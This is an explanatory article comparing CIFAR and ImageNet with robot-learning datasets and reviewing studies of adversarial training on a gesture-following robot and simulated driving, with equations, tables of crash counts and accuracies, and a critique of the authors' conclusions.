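# Image benchmarks such as CIFAR and ImageNet compared with robot-learning datasets: resolution, sample count and evaluation

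## What image benchmarks and robot datasets contain, and how each is scored

An image benchmark is a fixed collection of pictures with agreed labels that researchers use to compare programs that recognise what a picture shows. They train a neural network (a function with many adjustable values, called parameters) on most of the pictures, then count how many of the rest it labels correctly. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the best-known image benchmarks. Much of what researchers know about the robustness of vision networks, meaning how well they keep working when the input changes slightly or conditions differ from those in training, comes from these two.

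Robot learning uses similar networks as policies, or controllers, which take in sensor measurements and output the robot's next action, such as a steering command or a joint movement. Engineers often train a policy by imitation learning. They record demonstrations, which are runs of the task by a human or an expert program, and adjust the network until it reproduces the recorded actions. Once the policy controls the robot, each action changes what the camera records next. How far findings from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet apply to such a system depends partly on how much the datasets differ in image size, number of examples and scoring method.

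### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of an older web collection called 80 million tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, for a total of 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. CIFAR-100 also has 60,000 images of this size, but in 100 classes. Both datasets are scored by accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly.

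ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Papers that quote an "ImageNet accuracy" usually mean accuracy on a subset, the 1,000 classes of a yearly competition that began in 2010. That subset has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and was the same for the 2012 and 2017 competitions. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, voted on whether each one showed the intended object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

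The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers mostly score themselves on the 50,000 validation images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. Each image has a single label even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a network that answers "apple" is not really wrong. The competition therefore used top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses. Top-1 error considers only the best guess, and ordinary accuracy is 100% minus top-1 error. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order.

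ImageNet photographs vary in size. *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022) gives an average of 472 pixels wide by 405 high. Most networks need inputs of a fixed size, so the photographs are first resized and cropped. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which describes the network that won the 2012 competition, reduced every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random 224 × 224 patches. The usual test procedure, as *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes it, scales the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crops a 224 × 224 square from the centre. The network thus receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 picture.

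### Recordings from robots

A typical robot-learning dataset consists of recordings, each a sequence of frames from one or a few cameras. Every frame comes with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected such a dataset for *VISTA 2.0* by driving a Lexus for about three hours, by day and night, in sun and rain, in town and country. The camera took 30 frames a second, and the recorded action was the curvature of the car's path, which measures how sharply the driver was turning.

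Robot arms usually need more than one camera view. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a policy for a ball-pouring task that takes in one picture from a camera beside the robot, one from a camera on its wrist, and the robot's joint measurements. It predicts a short sequence of joint commands and a gripper action. The arm carries out the start of that sequence, then the cameras take new pictures and the policy predicts again.

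Consecutive frames in a sequence are nearly identical. At 50 km/h, a car moves less than half a metre between two frames of a 30-per-second camera, so the second frame adds almost nothing to the first. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock et al., 2018) contrasts this stream of strongly correlated images with the habit in computer vision of treating every image as independent. The number of frames therefore overstates how much a robot dataset contains. The effective sample count, which is the number of independent situations in the data, is a better measure but harder to determine.

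Some robot datasets resemble small image benchmarks. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person, who switches it on and off with hand gestures (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021). A network sorts the camera images into three classes: idle, enable and disable. The follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), reports a total of 2,029 images, with 90% used for training.

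Side by side, the datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Camera resolution (pixels) | Network input (pixels) | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 (image file) | 32 × 32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Accuracy on the test images |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Varies; average 472 × 405 | 224 × 224 | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation | Top-1 or top-5 error on the validation images |
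| Gesture set | 256 × 256 (image file) | 256 × 256 | 2,029 images | Accuracy on separate images; misread gestures on the robot |
| Driving set | 960 × 600 | 160 × 48 | About 200,000 frames from two hours | Crashes in simulated drives |
| Robot-arm set | Two colour cameras, one on the wrist | – | Demonstrations of ball pouring | Performance on the real arm |

The driving row combines figures from two projects. Lechner and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the input size and score but not the frame count or camera resolution. Those two figures come from *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023), which used the same type of car, camera and simulator as Amini and colleagues. The 2023 figures show the scale of such data but may not match the 2022 set exactly. The arm row has no count because the number of demonstrations varies greatly between arm projects.

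### Camera resolution and input resolution

Robot datasets can have high-resolution camera images but much smaller network inputs. The driving set's camera frames are 960 × 600, or 576,000 pixels, which is larger than ImageNet's images. The driving network receives 7,680 pixels, one seventy-fifth as many. That is 23,040 numbers per image, less than a sixth of ImageNet's 150,528 and only seven and a half times CIFAR-10's 3,072.

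Camera resolution limits how much detail is available, such as whether a distant pedestrian covers three pixels or thirty. The frame is then shrunk to the input resolution, which limits the detail the network can use. Input resolution matters more in most robustness research, because in a typical laboratory attack the researcher changes the values that enter the network, after the shrinking. Theoretical results about how large a network must be to be robust are also stated in terms of the number of these values, called the input dimension, d. An attacker who can alter only the scene, or the frame as it leaves the camera, has a harder task because the change must survive the shrinking.

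Input size also affects ordinary accuracy. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) tested ResNet-50, a standard network, after training it on 224-pixel crops of ImageNet, and varied only the size of the test crop. Accuracy was 29.4% at 64 pixels, 65.4% at 128 and 77.0% at 224. It peaked at 78.4% with 288-pixel crops and fell to 76.6% at 448. Part of the reason is that objects appear at a different size in the test crops than in training. An accuracy figure for a vision network is therefore hard to interpret without the input size, as is a comparison between a benchmark and a robot.

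### The claim that benchmarks and robots differ in three ways

In a 2022 paper, Lechner and colleagues tested 456 models on three tasks to find out whether recent methods for making networks robust had become good enough for robots. They give three reasons to doubt that results on research datasets answer this question. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, much smaller than the images robot vision systems handle, such as the 256 × 256 images in the gesture set. ImageNet images have a realistic size, but typical robot datasets have "multiple orders of magnitude" fewer samples. Experiments on research datasets also often report static test metrics, which are scores on a fixed set of images, whereas a learned controller runs on a robot in a closed loop, where its outputs affect its next inputs.

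The figures in the table support this claim unevenly. On image size, the gesture set supports it, since each of its images contains 64 times as many numbers as a CIFAR image, but the driving network supports it much less. On sample count, ImageNet has about 630 times as many training images as the gesture set has images in total, close to three orders of magnitude, but only about six times as many as the driving set has frames. CIFAR-10 has fewer images than the driving set. The claim may still hold for the driving set, because 200,000 frames from two hours of driving contain far fewer than 200,000 separate situations.

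Lechner and colleagues followed their own advice on scoring for one of their three tasks, driving, where they ran the networks in a simulator and counted crashes. They scored the gesture network by its accuracy on 459 new pictures collected under conditions close to real use, and a third network, which steers the wheeled robot from laser range measurements, by its accuracy on held-out recordings. They tied both static scores to behaviour using thresholds from the 2021 trials on the physical robot, which did not perform acceptably below about 90% validation accuracy for gestures or 80% for steering. This is a sensible use of a static score, but the thresholds rest on a handful of trials with one robot.

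In a write-up of a 2016 workshop, Sünderhauf and other roboticists and vision researchers asked why deep learning in the real world falls short of its published benchmark results. They argued that a good summary statistic may show that a dataset has been solved without showing that "the problem itself has been solved". A robot meets settings that are not in the dataset, and its errors have physical consequences. They argued from experience, citing failures of autonomous vehicles, and did not measure how large the gap is or when it closes.

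### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Most of this robustness research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that alters the network's output. The 2021 paper by Lechner and colleagues shows one for the gesture robot, in which a pattern invisible to people turns a stop command into an activation command by shifting each colour value by at most 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

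The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any single value. With ε = 2, a value of 100 may become anything from 98 to 102. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the direction that does the most harm. Changes within a budget of 8 usually look like faint noise or are invisible.

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may use the full perturbation budget. In the 2022 gesture experiment, one network after standard training had a clean accuracy of 93.5% and a robust accuracy of 2.3%, the latter measured on different images with ε = 8. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of ordinary size, because proving that no harmful change exists for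 a given image is NP-hard. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might fool the network on more images, so the reported number is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for parameters θ that make the average error on the training data as small as possible:

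$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th of n training inputs, $y_i$ its correct answer, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output, and L the loss, a number that grows as output and correct answer move apart. Adversarial training replaces each input with the worst version of it that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu_i),\, y_i\big)$$

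The symbol $\mu_i$ is the change to the i-th input, and $\|\mu_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in that input. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum trains the network against it. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to standard training.

The inner maximum is too expensive to solve exactly at every training step, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method calculates, for each input value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and moves it by the full ε in that direction:

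$$\mu = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

An iterative version takes k smaller steps of ε/k and recalculates the directions after each one.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, standard training easily exceeds 96%, while TRADES, an adversarial training method that won a 2018 competition, reached 89%. We can't predict a robot's loss in performance from this seven-point drop on small images. A steering network has no classification accuracy because it outputs a curvature, not a class. The min-max formula still applies, with steering error as the loss, but the harm has to be measured another way, such as by counting crashes.

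### Scores on recorded data and scores from acting

An offline metric, also called a static or open-loop metric, is a score computed on recorded data without letting the robot act. CIFAR-10 accuracy is one example. For a driving policy, Amini and colleagues use the average squared difference between the curvature the human driver chose and the curvature the policy outputs for the same frame. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that such a test suits only policies trained by imitation learning, since it needs a demonstrator's action for comparison.

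Closed-loop evaluation runs the policy on a real robot or in a simulator, so that each action changes the next observation. Each attempt at a task is a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Amini and colleagues let the policy steer a simulated car and count a crash when the car strays more than two metres sideways from the human driver's path. Their simulator, VISTA, redraws recorded road images from the simulated car's current position. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, applies both kinds of test to the same two models. It measures prediction error on 240 fixed samples of left turns, right turns and straight road, and then failures over 150 simulated scenes.

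The two kinds of score can disagree because recorded data contain only the situations that the demonstrator got into. A policy that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the edge of the road, where the camera images are unlike any in training, so its next error may well be larger. Offline evaluation never includes those images, because every frame comes from the human's drive. In daytime camera tests by Amini and colleagues, a policy trained by plain imitation learning had about a fifth of the squared error of one also trained in simulation to recover from off-centre positions, but its crash rate was 0.080, against 0.002 for the other.

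Rank correlation measures how often such reversals happen across a group of policies. Researchers order the policies once by the offline score and once by closed-loop performance, and compare the two orderings. Spearman's ρ, the usual measure, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

for m policies without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy i. It is 1 for identical orderings, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If four policies come out in the same order except that the best two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8. Ranks are useful here because the scores themselves have different units, squared curvature on one side and crashes on the other. Low is good for some scores and high for others, so papers usually arrange the signs to make a positive ρ mean agreement.

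*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested models that take images and text on several levels of driving skill and compared the results for each level with closed-loop driving. Spearman's ρ was 0.664 for grounding, which is roughly whether a model connects words to the right things in the picture, 0.596 for putting a scene together and 0.418 for higher-level reasoning. Even the grounding results put many pairs of models in the wrong order. A ρ of 1 would still not show how often any model crashed. A rank correlation can justify using recorded data to choose one policy over another, but judging whether the chosen policy is safe enough to use requires its absolute failure rate.

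## Adversarial training tested on a mobile robot and a simulated car

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points. In 2021 Lechner and colleagues measured how much it worsens a robot's performance. They trained the networks of the wheeled robot that follows a person several times, under increasingly strict robustness requirements, and ran each version through the same seven trials. They also recorded each version's validation accuracy, so their results show how well accuracy on recorded data predicted the robot's behavior. Their 2022 follow-up tested whether newer training methods reduce the loss in performance, and added a simulated car.

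### The robot and its two networks

The robot carries a colour camera and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. A vision network reads the gestures that switch the robot on. Once on, the robot keeps facing the person from about one metre away, using a follow network that turns each LiDAR scan into one of seven movements: stay, forward, left forward, right forward, backward, left backward or right backward. Apart from a small program that remembers whether the robot is on or off, the networks control the motors directly, so a wrong output causes a wrong action.

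The vision network is a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues retrained only its last few layers on 1,825 gesture images, to keep it from memorising such a small set. They trained three versions with the fast gradient sign method, at perturbation budgets ε of 0 (standard training), 1 and 2. The follow network is much smaller, with nine layers. They trained it on 2,705 scans and validated it on another 570.

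### Errors that accuracy does not tell apart

Accuracy counts errors regardless of when or where they happen. TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021) gives the example of two networks that are both wrong 5% of the time. One makes scattered errors, which do little harm to a robot that decides several times a second, while the other makes several errors in a row and makes the robot crash. Lechner added in written comments for the article that the size of an error also matters. Mistaking a truck for a pedestrian can have much worse consequences than mistaking it for a car, though both count as one error.

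The 2021 paper therefore defines three kinds of error, each in terms of the loss L and a threshold η above which the loss is unacceptable.

A transient error occurs when the loss exceeds η at one input x′ but stays below η at every other input within a small distance of x′. For example, a robot makes a transient error if it switches itself on because of one odd camera frame but reads the frames around it correctly.

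With a systematic error, the loss exceeds η on every input in the data, as it would for a controller that always steers too far to the left.

A conditional error is confined to a region $\mathcal{D}$ of the data, for example all scans taken in narrow passages. The average loss is above η inside the region and below η outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big] > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\notin\mathcal{D}}\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\big] < \eta$$

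Lechner and colleagues treat transient and systematic errors as extreme cases of the conditional error. The error is transient if the region shrinks to a single point, and systematic if it grows to cover all the data. This lets them study all three kinds with one theorem.

### Safety-domain training

Ordinary adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training example. That suits camera images but not a rule such as "never drive forward when something is directly ahead", which covers a huge number of possible scans, most of them unlike any training example. Lechner and colleagues generalised the method so that it could enforce such rules. An engineer specifies k safety domains $D_1,\dots,D_k$, each a set of inputs with a required output $z_i$, and training minimises

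$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\max_{\tilde{x}\in D_i} L\big(z_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the standard training error. The right-hand sum adds up the worst error in each safety domain, weighted by λ. Adversarial training is the special case in which every domain is the ε-neighbourhood of a training example, the required output is that example's label, and the left-hand sum is empty.

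One way to handle the maximum is to search for a bad input by following the gradient, as in ordinary adversarial training. This takes little compute, but the search may miss the worst input, so it provides no guarantee. Another way is interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each input can take within the domain and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs the network could produce. This gives an upper bound on the loss, though the bound may be far above the true loss. Training against this bound yields a certified network, one with a proof that it obeys the rule everywhere in the domain. Lechner and colleagues used the gradient method for the vision network and interval bound propagation for the follow network.

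The rules for the follow network concern 240 of its 541 laser rays. Each of these rays has its own domain, a set of scans for which the network may only stay or move backward in some direction. Safety level 0 is standard training without any rule. At level 1, the rule applies when the ray and both its neighbours measure 20 centimetres or less, while all other rays may read anything from 0 to 3 metres. Level 2 requires only one short ray, and level 3 also extends the other rays' range to 4 metres. Every scan covered by one level is also covered by the next.

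### The theorem and what it needs

The theorem says that a network trained in this way has a smaller expected loss inside the safety domains than outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(y,f_\theta(x)) \,\Big|\, x\in\textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(y,f_\theta(x)) \,\Big|\, x\notin\textstyle\bigcup_i D_i\Big]$$

It requires that the network do no better on new data than on its training data, that the domains be bounded, and that no training example inside a domain have a label that contradicts the rule. It also assumes that training continues until the worst loss in any domain is at most a threshold δ, and that the total training loss cannot fall below δ. The last condition excludes tasks easy enough for the network to fit perfectly.

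Training has pushed the worst-case loss inside each domain down to δ, so no input there has a loss above δ. The expected loss over the whole data distribution is at least the training loss, which is at least δ, so the inputs outside the domains must have an average loss of at least δ. Strictly, this proof requires the standard part of the training loss to reach δ by itself. The paper's condition is weaker, because it applies to the total loss, including the safety term.

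Even so repaired, the theorem is weak support for the claim that adversarial training damages robots. It compares two regions for one network, and doesn't compare that network with one that had standard training. A network whose errors became rarer inside the domains and stayed the same outside would satisfy it perfectly well. To show that safety training adds new errors, Lechner and colleagues need two more assumptions. Locality says that the network's performance on one input does not depend on inputs more than a distance K away. Training stability says that training the network again gives roughly the same loss on each example. Suppose then that safety training made some input worse, and that this input lay further than K from every domain. By locality the domains could not have affected it, and by stability a retrained network without any domains would do equally badly there. But a network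 without domains is just a standard one, which contradicts the supposition. The new errors must therefore lie outside the domains but near their borders. (The paper's formula has the inequality the wrong way round, although its heading and its results make the intended meaning clear.)

Neither assumption is obviously true. All inputs pass through the same parameters, so a change that helps with one scan can alter the output for a very different one. Retraining is not always stable either. In the follow-up, Lechner and colleagues trained each gesture network five times, and a ResNet101 with standard training had a standard deviation of 7.3 points in its accuracy on new photographs. Lechner told TechTalks that the theoretical contributions were "limited" and suggest that adversarial training gives some parts of the data more weight at the expense of others. That is a fair reading, and the rest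 of the argument depends on the robot trials.

### Misread gestures

The experimenters tested each version of the vision network in seven scenarios, including a person wearing a surgical mask, direct sunlight, artificial lighting and calling the robot out of a garage. They counted every misread gesture that switched the robot on or off without a command, but not errors that had no effect, such as reading "enable" when the robot was already on.

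| Training budget ε | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean validation accuracy | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The robot misread two gestures with each of the versions that reached 98.4% and 92.8% validation accuracy, and nine times as many with the version that reached 71.9%. Misreadings therefore did not rise in proportion to validation error, which went from 1.6% to 7.2% and then 28.1%. Two misreadings per version are too few to reveal a moderate difference between the better two. Lechner and colleagues later drew a requirement of about 90% validation accuracy from these trials, but that figure is rough, because any threshold between 71.9% and 92.8% would have fitted the results.

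At ε = 2, each of the seven scenarios had between one and five misreadings. Lechner and colleagues conclude from this spread that adversarial training causes transient errors. Lechner told TechTalks that the robot "sporadically" turned itself on and off, which fits that description. But counting misreadings per scenario does not test whether an error meets the definition of transient, which requires correct outputs for all the similar images around the wrong one.

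The second column also raises a doubt about the training itself. Roughly 45% of the gesture images show the idle class, so a network that always answered "idle" would score about 45%. The version trained at ε = 2 scored 32.5% on attacked images, although it had trained on such images. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy and added almost no robustness, possibly in part because the experimenters retrained only the last few layers. In the follow-up they retrained every layer, and a ResNet50 at ε = 2 reached 98.7% validation accuracy on clean images and 96.0% under attack at the same ε. Some of the loss reported in 2021 therefore came from how the networks were trained, though a substantial loss remained in the 2022 tests on new photographs.

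### Where the LiDAR networks failed

The experimenters judged the follow network by whether the robot manoeuvred correctly through an entire scenario. Only the network with standard training handled all seven scenarios.

| Safety level | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed | Scenarios failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 | None |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 | Around boxes, narrow hallway |
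| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 | Around boxes, narrow hallway, through a gate |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 | All |

Validation accuracy ranked the four networks in the same order as their performance on the robot (a rank correlation of 1), so recorded data alone would have been enough to choose the best one. But accuracy did not show how much worse the others would perform. When it fell from 84.7% to 76.8%, the robot completed two fewer of its seven tasks. At level 3, the network still classified more than half of the validation scans correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven classes, but the robot completed no tasks.

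Accuracy also could not show where the failures would occur. The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, close to the situations in which the rule forbids it. Surfaces in a narrow hallway are close to the robot, so a network that has learned to stop for any short laser reading will not drive through. Every scenario in which the level 1 network failed also made the stricter networks fail. These results are good evidence for conditional errors near the borders of the safety domains, and they are much closer to the theory's prediction than the gesture results are.

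The level 3 figures may have a simple explanation. Four of the seven movements do not go forward, and the scans are spread evenly over the seven classes. A network that got those four right and never drove forward would score 4/7, or 57.1%, almost exactly the 57.3% that the level 3 network reached in training. If that is what happened, the network was safe because it had stopped driving forward. This cannot be confirmed from the average over all seven classes, which would be the same if the errors were spread evenly among them.

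The standard network also had a serious weakness. Lechner and colleagues found a scan that indicated a large object 10 centimetres ahead, yet made the network output "forward". The networks at level 1 and above are provably immune to this. But nobody attacked the robot in the trials, and Lechner told TechTalks that the standard network was never seen to crash it. Whether the certified networks are worse overall depends on how often the dangerous scans would come up in use, which can't be determined from seven scenarios with a single pass or fail per network.

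### Remedies from image classification

By 2022 several methods had improved the balance between accuracy and robustness on research datasets. Lechner and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to test whether these methods also help robots. Their baseline was a convolutional network (CNN), the usual design for images, which slides small filters across the picture.

The most direct remedy is a larger network, because theory suggests that fitting data robustly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Another is stronger weight decay, which penalizes large parameters during training. A more thorough design change is to use a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to relate to one another through self-attention. Earlier comparisons had found ViTs less sensitive than CNNs to hidden objects, changed conditions and adversarial attacks.

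Using a smooth activation function is a smaller change. An activation function is the simple non-linear step that a network applies after each layer. The most common one, ReLU, outputs max(0, x) and has a sharp corner at zero. SiLU outputs $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which has a similar shape without the corner. The evidence for SiLU on small images was already mixed. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. With ReLU, its robust accuracy was 82.46% on the training images and 49.25% on the test images. With SiLU, it was 56.15% and 48.91%. The gap shrank from 33 points to 7, almost entirely because training accuracy fell, and clean test accuracy dropped from 83.73% to 80.55%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU raised robust test accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29%.

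Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the same gap. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) documents how large it can be. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. With standard training the corresponding gap stays below 10 points. The proposed cure is to make the network robust to small changes in its own parameters as well as in its inputs:

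$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\mu_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\mu_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here v is a change to the parameters θ, and its size in each layer may not exceed a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's parameters. Each training step first finds harmful changes to a batch of images, then finds the v that most raises the loss on the whole batch. It calculates the parameter update at θ + v, restores the original parameters and applies the update to them. After this training, small parameter changes make little difference to the loss, and networks with this property have a smaller gap between training and test robustness. This looks promising for robots, since small datasets are easy to memorise.

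### Crashes in simulated driving

For the driving task, Lechner and colleagues compared five network designs. The baseline CNN had 440,000 parameters, and an enlarged version had 7.7 million. The vision transformer had 2.0 million parameters and divided the image into 40 patches. The other two designs were the baseline CNN with SiLU activations and the baseline with five times the weight decay. They used both standard and adversarial training on each design. The adversarial training used the iterative fast gradient sign method with perturbation budgets from 1 to 8.

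Each network then drove 400 times in the VISTA simulator, 100 times each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training data included summer and winter but no autumn or night driving, and the tests used separate summer and winter recordings. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. Crash counts at three of the nine budgets show the pattern.

| Design | Summer and winter, 200 runs (ε = 0 / 1 / 8) | Autumn, 100 runs (ε = 0 / 1 / 8) | Night, 100 runs (ε = 0 / 1 / 8) |
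|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CNN | 0 / 0 / 63 | 1 / 30 / 85 | 36 / 78 / 87 |
| Enlarged CNN | 0 / 0 / 39 | 1 / 14 / 86 | 52 / 90 / 94 |
| Vision transformer | 0 / 2 / 9 | 0 / 43 / 78 | 68 / 69 / 64 |
| CNN with SiLU | 3 / 5 / 159 | 1 / 45 / 91 | 71 / 79 / 94 |
| CNN with more weight decay | 0 / 0 / 86 | 7 / 32 / 87 | 62 / 60 / 95 |

With standard training, four of the five designs completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without a crash. With adversarial training at large perturbation budgets, none drove safely. At ε = 8 in familiar conditions, the vision transformer crashed 9 times in 200 runs and the enlarged CNN 39 times, compared with 63 for the baseline. More weight decay helped only at small budgets. SiLU made driving much worse, with 159 crashes, although it had little effect on robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

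The autumn runs are the most informative because the networks had not been trained on that season. After adversarial training at ε = 1, an invisible perturbation, the baseline CNN still had no crashes in summer and winter, but in autumn it crashed 30 times in 100 runs, compared with once after standard training. The vision transformer's autumn crashes rose from 0 to 43. A test in familiar conditions, even a closed-loop one, would have shown almost no harm from adversarial training at this budget. An unfamiliar season is a more ordinary problem for a car than an attacker who controls its camera image.

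At night even the standard networks crashed in 36 to 71 of 100 runs, so these counts are weaker evidence about adversarial training. It reduced crashes in only two cases, from 68 to 64 for the vision transformer at ε = 8 and from 62 to 60 for the network with more weight decay at ε = 1. The best result at night, 36 crashes, came from standard training.

All these drives took place in a simulator, with one trained network for each design and budget. Some crash counts vary erratically between neighbouring budgets, so differences of a few crashes may not mean much. The cars also drove without an attacker, so the counts measure the harm adversarial training does to ordinary driving but not its benefit, which would be fewer crashes under attack. That is the right comparison for a designer who expects no attack.

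### New photographs of gestures

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues suspected that their validation images were too easy because they came from the same time and place as the training images, so they collected 459 new ones at another time and location. Switching a ResNet50 from standard training to adversarial training with a budget of 4 lowered its clean accuracy from 99.5% to 96.8% on the old validation images and from 93.5% to 68.6% on the new ones.

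Robust accuracies are available only for the old validation images. The results below combine the two sets and show accuracy either under ordinary conditions or under attack with ε = 8.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new photographs | Robust accuracy at ε = 8, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
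| ViT-Large | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | ε = 8, with adversarial weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Larger CNNs did not do better. A ResNet152, with 58 million parameters against the ResNet50's 24 million, scored 44.4% on the validation images after training at ε = 8, both with and without an attack. That is about the share of idle images, so the network had probably stopped distinguishing gestures. Vision transformers did benefit from size. ViT-Large, with 304 million parameters, had the best clean accuracy of all adversarially trained networks at ε = 1 and ε = 2. At those values of ε it also scored higher on the new photographs than after standard training, although the differences of about four points are close to the spread between repeated training runs.

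ViT-Small with standard training had the best clean accuracy in the experiment, 94.1%, but an attack at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 0.8%. ViT-Large with adversarial weight perturbation had a clean accuracy of 88.9%, 5.2 points lower, and a robust accuracy of 89.7%.

In this row, the gain in robustness is about 17 times the loss of nominal accuracy. That does not fit the conclusion of Lechner and colleagues, who wrote in the abstract of the March 2023 journal version that the loss "still outweighs the improved robustness by an order of magnitude". An earlier wording compared the harm done by adversarial training with the improvement from the new methods, which they put at single-digit percentages. That doesn't fit either, because adversarial weight perturbation raised the clean accuracy of ViT-Large at ε = 8 from 47.2% to 88.9%. The conclusion describes the driving results reasonably well.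 For gestures, it holds for most of the networks tested but not for the best one.

There are good reasons not to draw the opposite conclusion. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, since an attacker can leave them unchanged. The last row seems to break this rule only because its two figures come from different images. On the new photographs, robust accuracy could be at most 88.9%, and possibly far less, given how much the old validation images overstated the ResNets' accuracy. The attack was also fairly simple, so the 89.7% is an upper limit. Both datasets are tiny, with about 200 validation images and 459 new ones. Accuracy on the new photographs is also an offline metric. Nobody tested how often this network would misread a gesture on the robot, where a network that loses five points of accuracy might do as well as the standard one, as the ε = 1 version did in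 2021, or might not.

### Certified LiDAR networks again

The follow-up also retrained the LiDAR network with more parameters, from the original 360,000 up to 5.7 million, and with more weight decay. It used ELU as the smooth activation function because SiLU dips before it rises, which interval bound propagation cannot handle. Each result is the average of five training runs.

Larger networks were slightly more accurate. At safety level 1, validation accuracy rose from 75.1% for the smallest network to 78.7% for the largest, and at level 2 the largest reached 78.5%. With standard training, the smallest network scored 83.2% and the largest 85.2%. At level 3, every network scored between 51% and 54%. Using ELU lowered accuracy by about ten points or more even without a safety rule, and with a safety rule every ELU network scored about 53%. Extra weight decay made the wider safety-trained networks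 worse and their results more erratic.

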